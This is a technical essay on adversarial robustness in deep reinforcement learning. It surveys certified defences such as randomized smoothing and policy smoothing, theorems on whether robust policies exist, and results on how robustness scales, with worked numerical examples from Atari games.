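Adding noise to the weights does not provide such a guarantee. NoisyNet's convolutional layers have no noise and can amplify a small change on the screen before it reaches the noisy layers, so knowing σ is not enough to bound the change's effect.

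Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certificate uses an estimate from samples. Cohen and colleagues sampled 100,000 noisy copies of each image and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. This took 15 seconds for a small photograph and 110 seconds for a larger one. Even if the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 copies, the proven radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

A larger σ extends the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier that did best at radius 0.5 got 67 per cent of unattacked pictures right, and 49 per cent provably right within that radius. The one that did best at radius 3 got 44 per cent of unattacked pictures right, and 12 per cent provably right within radius 3.

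### One grey level in every pixel

Take σ = 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is about 64 grey levels, and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is about 0.58. A change of 1/255 to all 28,224 inputs of a DQN has an ℓ2 length of

√28,224 × 1/255 = 168/255 ≈ 0.66.

The certificate does not cover this change, even though the noise in each pixel is typically 64 times as large as the change. It would cover the change if p were above about 0.996.

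A one-grey-level attack could still fail, because a particular policy may well withstand perturbations longer than R. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any such perturbation, there is some network with the same p whose answer would change, so nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

They also point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable. That does not help much here, because if doubling a frame's width and height allows twice the noise, it also doubles the ℓ2 length of a one-grey-level change to every pixel.

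Over an episode, the attacker's changes add up. If every observation changes by an ℓ2 length of ε, the total length over H observations is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√H.

Suppose the attacker can change each 84 × 84 frame only once, when it first appears. Changing every pixel by one grey level then gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 84/255, or about 0.33, per frame. The norm over all frames grows with the square root of their number, reaching 3.3 after 100 frames and 10.4 after 1,000. This growth matters only for certificates that cover the whole episode rather than single decisions.

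### Why certifying actions does not certify the return

If certificates cover every decision in an episode, the attacker cannot change any action, and the return stays the same. This guarantee fails if even one decision is uncovered. If 99 per cent of the decisions in a 1,000-step episode have certificates, the attacker can target the other ten. The first changed action may take the agent into states it would not otherwise have visited, where the certificates from the original episode do not apply. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that any bound on the return then becomes useless or impractical to compute.

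Certifying every action is also stricter than necessary, because a policy may keep its return even if an attacker can change many of its less important actions.

### Bounding the outcome of an episode

Kumar and colleagues therefore certify the outcome directly. Their *policy smoothing* adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation, and the policy acts on that single noisy copy, so it needs hardly any extra computation during play. Let p be the probability that the noisy agent achieves some result without an attacker, such as winning a round of Pong. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a total ℓ2 length of at most B, the agent still achieves the result with a probability of at least

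Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ).

The formula gives these guaranteed win rates:

| Win rate with noise but no attack | B = σ/2 | B = σ | B = 2σ | B = 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |

The formula is the same as for a single image, but it needed a new proof. An attacker who watches the agent's actions can learn something about the noise in earlier observations and choose later perturbations accordingly, so the attacked observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound still holds. An adaptive attacker can do no more harm than one who uses the entire perturbation budget on one input value of the first observation. The proof makes no assumptions about the environment or the network.

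For returns with many possible values, the method applies the bound at every threshold. If the noisy agent scores more than 10 points in 90 per cent of episodes, for example, an attacker with B = σ cannot push that share below 61 per cent. For non-negative returns, the mean follows from these shares:

E[G] = ∫₀^∞ P(G > x) dx.

Kumar and colleagues estimated the shares from 10,000 episodes per agent, with 95 per cent confidence. At the speeds they report, running those episodes takes a little over an hour for a one-round version of Pong and nearly four hours for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Training the same agents took 11 and 14 hours respectively.

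They also tested CartPole and Mountain Car, in which a car has to reach a goal within 999 steps. They report the certified returns only as curves. In two of the four tasks, one-round Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agent's guaranteed return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under an attack that used its budget only at critical moments. They don't claim this for the other two tasks. They also attacked the smoothed agents with gradients averaged over 128 draws of the noise, and did much less harm than the bound allows. They could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak.

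The budgets are small compared with the attacks described earlier. A round of Pong lasts about 100 steps, so changing every pixel of every frame by one grey level requires a total budget of about 3.3. With σ = 0.25, this is 13 times σ, and the guaranteed win rate is practically zero even if p is 0.99. Keeping the guaranteed win rate above one half would require σ to be about 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed win rate stays above one half only if the attack is limited to about three of the 100 frames, again changing every pixel by one grey level.

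The bound was useless for a full game of Pong, which is played to 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that the bound has to cover environments in which one early perturbation ruins all later rewards. In Pong, each round hardly depends on the previous one, so an attacker has to keep attacking. The budget needed to do the same harm in every round grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the noise the agent can tolerate does not grow. The theorem is still *tight*, because they constructed a one-step game in which an attacker does exactly as much harm as the theorem allows, so a better bound for Pong would have to use some knowledge of the game.

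### CROP's certificates for actions and returns

In their CROP framework, Wu and colleagues offer one certificate for actions and two approaches to the return. For actions, they average the network's Q-values over the noise. Let q₁ and q₂ be the averages for the best action and the runner-up, rescaled so that the lowest possible Q-value is 0 and the highest is 1. No perturbation shorter than

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

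changes the action. This radius can be much smaller than the one for a classifier, because a single action often makes little difference to the expected return. With q₁ = 0.6, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, for instance, it is only about 0.03.

The first approach to bounding the return, CROP-GRE, uses the same kind of noisy policy as Kumar and colleagues but limits the change to each observation to ε, for a total of at most ε√H. When ε√H equals σ, its lower bound on the mean return is below the noisy agent's mean by 80 per cent of the range of possible returns, or about 34 of the 42 points in a full game of Pong. Wu and colleagues consider this bound too loose for practical use. Their bound on the median return is better. Under the same attack, the median cannot fall below the 16th percentile of the returns the agent earns with noise alone.

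Wu and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover an attacker who adapts to the noise. However, Kumar and colleagues' theorem applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether the return exceeds a given score. Applying it to the median gives the same formula, so the median bound appears to hold against adaptive attackers too.

The other approach, CROP-LoRE, searches through possible games. It applies to a policy that averages its Q-values over many noisy copies of the observation before each decision. For a given ε, the radii determine which actions an attacker could cause in each state. The algorithm follows every course of the game that these actions can produce and finds the lowest return. This works against adaptive attackers, but it needs a deterministic game, a fixed starting state and a simulator that can go back to earlier states. The search can also grow exponentially. If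 the attacker can choose between two actions at 20 steps, there are about a million courses to check.

In a deterministic game with a fixed start, an agent could also ignore the screen and replay a winning sequence of actions, and then no change to its observations would affect it. Kumar and colleagues ruled this out by using versions of the Atari games with some randomness in how the game carries out the agent's actions.

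In Wu and colleagues' tests, how well each training method did depended heavily on the game. Freeway policies tolerated noise with σ as high as 1, perhaps because moving forward is nearly always a good choice, and RADIAL had the best certificates there. In Pong, the version of SA-DQN that trains with bounds instead of PGD had the best certificates, but the suitable noise levels were only 0.01 to 0.03. Even with q₁ = 0.99 and q₂ = 0.01, a σ of 0.03 gives a radius of 0.07, about a fifth of the length of a change of one grey level to every pixel in a single frame.

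The search could guarantee a non-zero return in Pong only for small ε and small σ. But over a wide range of budgets, its lower bound matched the policy's return under a PGD attack. In those cases the worst possible return is known, apart from the small chance of a sampling error, because the attack reduced the return to the certified minimum. Some policies had very different certificates even though they did equally well under PGD.

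### Bounds that give more weight to bad episodes

A guaranteed mean can still allow rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore bound an average that gives low returns more weight:

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(β · G) ], with β < 0.

When β is close to zero, U is roughly the mean return plus β/2 times its variance, so an unreliable policy scores lower than a steady one with the same mean. If the return is 1 in 90 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest, the mean is 0.9, and U at β = −0.6 is about 0.87.

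Their method extends *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which finds a lower bound on the mean return by direct optimisation instead of going through thresholds. An attack changes how likely each possible episode is. For an ℓ1 budget of ε, the total variation distance between the attacked and unattacked distributions is at most

2Φ( ε/(2σ) ) − 1.

The method looks for the lowest U among all distributions within this distance. These distributions include many that no real attacker could produce, so the bound, though valid, may be loose. The search reduces to optimising two numbers using sampled episodes. A similar method handles ℓ2 budgets with a different measure of distance.

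The derivation assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first state. Kumar and colleagues proved that using the whole ℓ2 budget at the start is the worst case for the bound. An ℓ1 budget of ε never allows an ℓ2 length above ε, so their theorem appears to justify the assumption for both norms.

Li, Panda and Xiang ran experiments on three tasks: landing a simulated spacecraft, CartPole, and deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine. Training with a negative β, which makes the policy more cautious, generally raised the guaranteed return, even when they measured that return as an ordinary mean. The gain was greatest for large budgets. Too much caution lowered the guaranteed return again. In the landing task, it rose as the training β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the machine task, where a cautious policy repairs earlier, so a somewhat wrong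 reading is less likely to change its decision, but an overcautious policy loses return by repairing too often.

The tested budgets extend far beyond what the noise can protect against. In the landing task, σ was 0.05 and ε went up to 1. At ε = 0.2, the total variation distance is already 0.95, so the method must allow for an attacker who shifts 95 per cent of the probability to the worst episodes. The ℓ1 bound can therefore be only slightly better than the worst sampled return over most of the tested range. The paper presents the bounds as curves and does not discuss computing time or how much return the cautious policies lose when nobody attacks.

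### What the attacker may know, and what the set leaves out

A certificate on an episode's return holds against every attack in its set, subject to the sampling confidence. In the proof by Kumar and colleagues, the attacker may know the policy's weights, σ and all the noise from earlier steps, but not the current step's noise when choosing the perturbation. The guarantee applies only while the noise is being added, and only in an environment that behaves like the one that produced the sampled episodes.

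Many changes that look minor exceed the ℓ2 limit, usually including the small shifts of the frame that defeated hardened policies. Changing one pixel from black to white produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1, which is larger than the radius of 0.58 in the example above.

The reference return also affects whether a certificate proves that the weakness is gone. Suppose an undefended Pong agent wins every round when nobody attacks, and the noisy agent wins 90 per cent. For B = σ, the guaranteed win rate is 61 per cent, which is 39 percentage points below the undefended agent's. The noise causes ten points of that loss even without an attack. If the tolerated loss is 40 points, the certificate proves that the noisy agent has no harmful perturbations within that budget. If the tolerated loss is between 10 and 39 points, the certificate doesn't establish whether harmful perturbations exist. If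 it is below 10 points, the noisy agent fails the standard without any attack.

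## Arguments for and against a fundamental limit

A certificate covers one policy and one set of perturbations, and a successful attack defeats one policy, so neither shows how well the best possible policy could do. Several theorems address that question, but they seem to disagree because they start from different premises. Some imply that every policy must lose return to an attacker, while others imply that some policy loses nothing.

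### Two states that can look the same

Suppose an environment has two states, L and R. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going left in L or right in R, and 0 otherwise. Without an attacker, the sensors produce the observation x_L in L and x_R in R. If these are at most 2ε apart, their midpoint is within ε of both, so an attacker who can change each observation by up to ε can show the agent the midpoint in either state.

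A *memoryless* policy, which chooses its action from the current observation alone, goes left with some probability q when it sees the midpoint. It then earns q on average in L and 1 − q in R. These averages add up to 1, so no memoryless policy can earn more than 1/2 on average in both states, regardless of the network's size or training.

If x_L and x_R are more than 2ε apart, the observations the attacker can show in L don't overlap with those it can show in R, so a policy that goes left for the first set and right for the second always earns 1.

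The damage also depends on the stakes. If a wrong action costs c_L in L and c_R in R, the best random choice keeps the larger of the two expected losses down to

c_L · c_R / (c_L + c_R).

This is 1/2 when both mistakes reduce the return by 1, but less than 0.01 when one of them reduces it by 0.01. Confusing two states is therefore serious only if both mistakes greatly reduce the return.

An attacker whose budget is one grey level per pixel can make two Atari frames identical only if no pixel differs between them by more than two grey levels. Moving a bright ball by one pixel on a dark background changes some pixels by far more than that. Lost information is therefore an unlikely reason for a Pong agent's score to fall from 21 to −21 under such an attack. It is a likely reason if the attacker can repaint a whole patch of the screen and erase the ball. The question is harder for robots, because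 sensor readings vary continuously and every state has others whose readings differ from its own by no more than twice the attacker's budget.

### Why no policy may be best in every state

Zhang and colleagues studied the general case, which they call a *state-adversarial Markov decision process* (SA-MDP). In each state s, an attacker ν replaces the agent's observation with ν(s), chosen from the allowed set B(s), but does not change the true state. The attacker is memoryless and always shows the agent the same observation in the same state.

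An ordinary decision process always has a policy that is best from every state, and that policy can be deterministic. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither property is guaranteed in an SA-MDP, where each policy faces its own strongest attacker. Their counterexample is the three-state problem in which the usual optimal policy earns nothing. Moving from state 1 to state 2 earns a reward of 1, while staying in state 1 earns 0. In states 2 and 3, staying earns 1, while moving earns 0 and leads from 2 to 3 or from 3 to 1. The attacker can show the agent any of the three observations in any state. With a discount factor of 0.99, earning 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 100.

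| Memoryless policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The first four rows come from the paper, and the last follows from the same rules. No memoryless policy is best from all three states. To be best everywhere, a policy would have to match the 100 that "always stay" earns from states 2 and 3. In those states the attacker can show it the observation of state 1, so it would have to stay with certainty whatever it observes. But then it would also stay in state 1 and earn nothing there.

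This theorem rules out only a policy that is best from every starting state at once, which is more than a defender needs. If the starting state is fixed and there are finitely many states, some memoryless policy always achieves the highest guaranteed return. From state 2 that return is 100, so the attacker does no harm. From state 1 the attacker does reduce the return, because it makes the observations useless, as in the two-state example.

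### What memory can recover

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* notes that when part of the state is hidden, the best policy typically depends on the agent's history. Zhang and colleagues suggest such policies as a topic for further work, and a very simple one recovers almost all of the reward in their own counterexample. Suppose the agent can see its rewards and the attacker cannot alter them. The agent ignores its observations and stays where it is, except that it moves once after any step that gave no reward. Starting in state 2 or 3, it earns 100. Starting in state 1, it earns nothing on the first step, moves to state 2 on the second, and earns 1 per step from then on, for a total of 99.

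More often the history is only partly informative. An agent's *belief* is what it can infer from that history about the true state. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the agent keeps a set of possible true states, all within ε of the current observation, and chooses actions for the worst case in that set. In large problems, a recurrent network uses past observations and actions to propose a limited number of candidate states.

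For example, a robot on a track reads its position as 10, and an attacker can shift each reading by up to 5, so the true position is between 5 and 15. The robot then moves forward by exactly 4, which puts it between 9 and 19. If the next reading is 12, the position must also be between 7 and 17, so the two readings together place it between 9 and 17.

An attacker can prevent this by adding 5 to every reading. The readings then agree with the robot's movements, and the range never shrinks. Memory helps when the false readings contradict each other or the known dynamics. But even an agent with memory can't distinguish two whole histories that stay within 2ε of each other at every step and give the same rewards, even if they need different actions. Lost information is therefore still an obstacle, but it applies to histories instead of single observations, which usually makes it weaker.

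According to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), finding the best defence, even approximately, is NP-hard in general when the attacker can alter observations. This means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. If the attacker cannot alter observations, the paper's method finds optimal memoryless defences efficiently. The hardness result concerns the worst cases, so a particular game may still be easy to solve.

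### An optimal policy that attacks cannot hurt

The opposing result is the theory behind CAR-DQN, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. Let Q* be the true optimal Q-values, and let B_ε(s) contain every state within ε of s. Inside this set, they single out the states with the same best action as s:

B*_ε(s) = { s′ in B_ε(s) : argmax_a Q*(s′, a) = argmax_a Q*(s, a) }.

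Their *consistency assumption* is that no allowed perturbation makes a state look like one where a different action is best, which they write as B_ε(s) = B*_ε(s) for every state s.

Under this assumption, they prove that some deterministic memoryless policy does at least as well from every state as any other policy when each faces its strongest attacker. This is the ordinary optimal policy, which takes the best action for whatever state it appears to be in. By assumption, that action is also the best one for the state it is really in, so even under attack the policy earns as much as any policy could without an attacker.

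So the assumption does nearly all the work, and the value of the theorem depends on how often it is true.

### How often the assumption holds

Taken literally, the assumption that changes smaller than ε leave the best action unchanged almost never holds when the states form a continuous, connected space. A series of steps shorter than ε can connect any two states, so if no such step changes the best action, the same action must be best in every state.

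Li and colleagues accept that there are exceptions but argue that they are rare. They prove that every exceptional state lies within ε of either a tie between actions or a point where Q* jumps. They estimate the volume of these states at around ε^d, where d is the number of dimensions, which would be extremely small for images. But this estimate holds only if the number of tied states is finite. A tie between two actions is a single equation, and its solutions usually form a surface. Suppose a flat surface of ties, parallel to one face, cuts a ten-dimensional unit cube in half. With an ε of 0.05, 10 per cent of the cube's volume lies within ε of that surface. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the states within reach of a single tied point fill only a cube with sides of 0.1, which is one ten-billionth of the volume.

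There is a better defence of their conclusion, because a wrong action near a tie costs little. Suppose that Q* changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. If the attacker makes state s look like s′, the policy takes the action a′ that is best in s′. Compared with the best action a*, it loses

Q*(s, a*) − Q*(s, a′) ≤ [ Q*(s′, a*) + Kε ] − [ Q*(s′, a′) − Kε ] ≤ 2Kε.

The discounted losses over an episode add up to at most 2Kε/(1 − γ). So if Q* is smooth enough, the ordinary optimal policy loses little to a small attack, whether or not the consistency assumption holds. The loss can be large where Q* jumps.

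Li and colleagues expect Q-values to be continuous in robotics because physical laws are often smooth. That seems doubtful for walking robots. Their feet hit the ground, and they fall over if they tip slightly too far, so Q* can change very steeply. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, but a robot's motors accept a continuous range of torques, and the best torque usually differs a little between neighbouring states. Strict consistency then fails nearly everywhere, even where the loss of reward is trivial.

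Games fit the assumption better. Real frames tend to differ visibly, so they don't form a connected space at the scale of one grey level. A perturbed frame is normally one that the game never produces, so Q* is undefined for it. The natural requirement is then that frames which need different actions lie more than 2ε apart, as in the two-state example.

A year later, in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the assumption about the environment with a restriction on the attacker, who may only choose observations from B*(s). The existence result still holds, and they call the difference between this setting and an SA-MDP negligible in complex environments. But a real attacker has no reason to respect the restriction, and the perturbations it excludes are exactly the ones that could hurt the optimal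 policy. The new version is therefore more general mathematically but doesn't resolve the practical question.

The best support for their view comes from experiments in the 2024 paper, which tested several trained policies on four Atari games with a perturbation budget of one grey level. The table gives the lower of the scores under two attacks, ten-step PGD and a gradient attack that makes the preferred action less likely. It also gives the share of decisions that no allowed perturbation can change.

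| Game | Ordinary DQN: no attack, attacked | Robust policy | No attack | Attacked | Decisions certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21, −21 | SA-DQN, trained with bounds | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9, 0 | SA-DQN, trained with bounds | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,317, 0 | CAR-DQN, trained with bounds | 1,350 | 1,347 | 97.4% |
| RoadRunner | 41,492, 0 | CAR-DQN, trained with bounds | 49,500 | 48,050 | 94.7% |

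In Pong, the robust policy had a perfect score and, to the precision reported, a certificate for every decision, meaning that no perturbation of one grey level could have changed its actions in the episodes tested. This is a counterexample to the claim that every neural network policy must be vulnerable to perturbations of this size. In Freeway, the robust policy was also fully certified, but it scored about four points lower than the ordinary DQN. A better attack might still exploit the uncertified decisions in the other two games, since neither of the attacks tested plans ahead.

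### Theorems about high-dimensional inputs

Several theorems about image classifiers seem to show that adversarial examples are inevitable when inputs have many dimensions. In a simple example, each picture has 28,224 inputs, all independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and is classified by whether its total brightness is above or below average. The total has a standard deviation of about 48.5. Raising or lowering every input by 1/255 moves the total by about 111, or 2.3 standard deviations, so an attacker can change the class of nearly 98 per cent of the pictures, even though hardly any two look alike. In high dimensions, most of the volume lies close to a boundary like this one.

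Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √500.

An error rate of one in a thousand gives a distance of about 0.14, less than half the gap between the spheres. Pushing the errors as far away as the gap would require an error rate on the order of one in 100 billion. But a perfectly robust classifier exists, because a point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it. The theorem links robustness to accuracy but does not limit how accurate a classifier can become. It also assumes that points are spread evenly over a sphere, which game frames are not. It therefore does not apply to a policy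 that makes no mistakes on the frames a game can produce, like the certified one in Pong.

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) covers pictures of any kind with pixel values from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures, and let U be the highest density of that class's true pictures, where 1 would mean an even spread over the whole cube. The share of them that are misclassified, or have a differently classified picture within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

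1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

Changing every value in a DQN's input by one grey level gives an ε of about 0.66. The bound is then 94 per cent if U is 1, and it drops to zero once U exceeds about 16. U is easily larger than that for real frames. If just five of the 28,224 inputs never rise above half brightness, the frames fit into 1/32 of the cube, and U is at least 32. Shafahi and colleagues recognise that the premise about U is the weak point, and that the complexity of the images matters as well as their number of pixels.

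Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) avoid the density problem in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier*. They assume that a smooth function generates pictures from independent Gaussian numbers, and that each unit of change in those numbers changes the picture by at most K. In the simplest case, with two equally likely classes, at least 95 per cent of pictures are then within a distance of 2K of a picture that the classifier labels differently.

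Whether a perturbation of size 2K is small depends on d. Two random pictures can be about K√(2d) apart, so with d = 1,000 the perturbation is less than a twentieth of that distance. But a frame of Pong depends on very few quantities, mainly the positions of the ball and the two paddles. Including the ball's velocity gives d = 6, and the perturbation is then more than half the typical distance, which is not small. Sprites that appear and disappear also violate the smoothness premise.

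The bounds from Shafahi et al. and Fawzi et al. apply to the correct labelling as much as to a trained network. If nearly every picture of a cat is within ε of a picture of a dog, the classes themselves are that close, as in the two-state example but in many dimensions. For a policy, a changed action does harm only if it lowers the return, and when Q* is smooth, a change near a boundary between two actions lowers it only slightly.

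### Robust policies that exist but are hard to find

A robust policy may exist without any practical way to learn it. In *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a classification task in which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists. A modest number of examples contains enough information to identify the robust classifier, but any algorithm that uses the data only through approximate averages needs exponentially many averages to find it. Gradient descent is roughly this kind of algorithm, since it follows averages of gradients.

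The task was designed to be hard, and there is no evidence that Atari or robot control resembles it. Unlike the learner in that task, a reinforcement learning agent chooses its own data, since it can act to reach the states it needs to tell apart. Its designers can also read the ball's position directly from the simulator during training, which may remove the hard part.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar et al., 2018) gives a similar result about data. It describes a task with two overlapping Gaussian classes in which a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs on the order of √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For a DQN's input, √d is 168. This is a serious obstacle when the dataset is fixed, as with a collection of medical images. An agent in a simulator can collect more data by playing more,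 although this is harder for a physical robot.

Network size is the subject of *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, by Bubeck and Sellke (2021). Suppose a network with p weights fits n noisy examples with d inputs more closely than the noise justifies. Ignoring constants, its output must then change by at least

√(n · d / p)

per unit of change in the input. To be smooth, the network needs about n · d weights, where n would be enough for the fit alone. With a million stored frames, n · d is about 28 billion, while a standard DQN has about 1.7 million weights.

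The premises behind this calculation fit policies poorly. The theorem applies only to networks that memorise the noise in their training targets, which a DQN need not do. It also assumes that inputs vary across all their dimensions, and game frames do not. If the frames vary in only ten independent ways, the relevant product may be closer to 10 million. A network's outputs can also change sharply with the input in some places without affecting any decision.

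The choice of training loss also affects robustness. Li and colleagues proved in the 2024 paper that a network can have a small average error in its Q-values and still have errors near almost every state. For instance, on a line with ε = 0.01, suppose the network is wrong in a sliver of width 0.00002 once every 0.02. It is wrong in only a thousandth of states, but every state is within ε of a sliver. A small *maximum* error rules this out in their example. They confirmed the difference by changing only how the training loss combines errors. In RoadRunner, policies trained on the average error or the average squared error scored zero under attack, while the one trained on an approximation of the maximum still scored 48,050.

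This failure comes from the objective, which can be changed. Li and colleagues' PPO-style policies lost clean return when trained against the strongest attacker, but milder training attacks recovered most of it, so that loss also comes from the objective.

### Human vision and larger networks

Human play is evidence against a fundamental limit. A person playing Pong would not notice a change of one grey level and would play just as well. The perturbed frame must therefore still contain everything needed to play well, and at least one physical system, the human brain, can extract it. People evidently rely on features that survive the change, whereas ordinary networks also use fragile ones.

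The argument is a good one against the claim that small perturbations destroy the necessary information. It doesn't show that human vision has no adversarial examples, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that perturbations computed on several networks raised people's error rates when they saw each picture for only a fraction of a second. An Atari player also has little time per frame. The human example also doesn't show how to train a network to see in the same way.

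If the remaining gap were only a matter of scale, larger models and more data should close it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) is the most careful test of this. It measured how the robustness of CIFAR-10 classifiers grows with the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of synthetic pictures. When attacks could change each pixel by up to eight grey levels, the best classifier got about 74 per cent of attacked pictures right, three percentage points more than the previous record. Ordinary classifiers get nearly 100 per cent of unattacked pictures right.

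They extend the curves and predict that robustness will rise slowly and level off near 90 per cent, and that getting far beyond 74 per cent by scale alone is impractical. They estimate that people would also level off near 90 per cent on these pictures, because some attacks change a picture so much that it no longer shows its original class. About ten points of the shortfall therefore come from lost information, which no classifier can recover when attacks of that size are allowed. The other sixteen points come from pictures that people can still recognise.

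The 74 per cent figure dates from 2024 and may have been surpassed since. The plateau is an extrapolation, so a new method could break the trend. Scale has helped elsewhere. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion images from the web. This raised the best robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points against attacks that can change each pixel only by a limited amount.

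Scale can also mean more computation at the moment of decision. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that language models that reason before answering usually resist attacks better when they reason for longer, with some important exceptions. Most of the attacks were text, so the result is only suggestive for vision. A policy that must act many times a second also has little time to reason.

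None of these numbers applies directly to policies. The CIFAR-10 perturbation budget is eight times the usual one for Atari. In image classification, every mistake also counts equally, and there is no episode over which small errors can accumulate or cancel.

### Which limits apply to every learner

Sorting the arguments by what they would take to overcome separates the one real impossibility from the various kinds of difficulty.

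| Kind of limit | Argument | What could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States or whole histories that need different actions can look the same | A smaller attack budget, or a signal that the attacker cannot alter |
| Computation | The best defence is NP-hard to find, some robust classifiers are intractable to learn, and smooth fitting may need very large networks | Structure in the particular task, or more computing power |
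| Data | Robust learning can need many more examples | More play in a simulator |
| Present training methods | Average losses overlook small pockets of error, and training can stop at poor policies | Different losses, training attackers or architectures |

Only the limit of information applies to every possible learner. The geometric theorems belong in the same row when their premises make the true classes overlap. When the classes are well separated, as with the concentric spheres, the theorems describe the consequences of small errors, and better training can reduce those errors. Go also belongs in the lower rows, because perfect play exists but no defence tested so far has achieved it.

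For simulated robots, nobody can yet tell from the published scores how much of the lost return is unavoidable. One could estimate it for memoryless policies by recording the states that a strong policy visits and searching for pairs within 2ε of each other whose best actions differ. The formula for two states would then give the return lost by confusing each pair, which would show where information is missing. If these losses were small, most of the lost return on robots such as Walker2d would be due to training.
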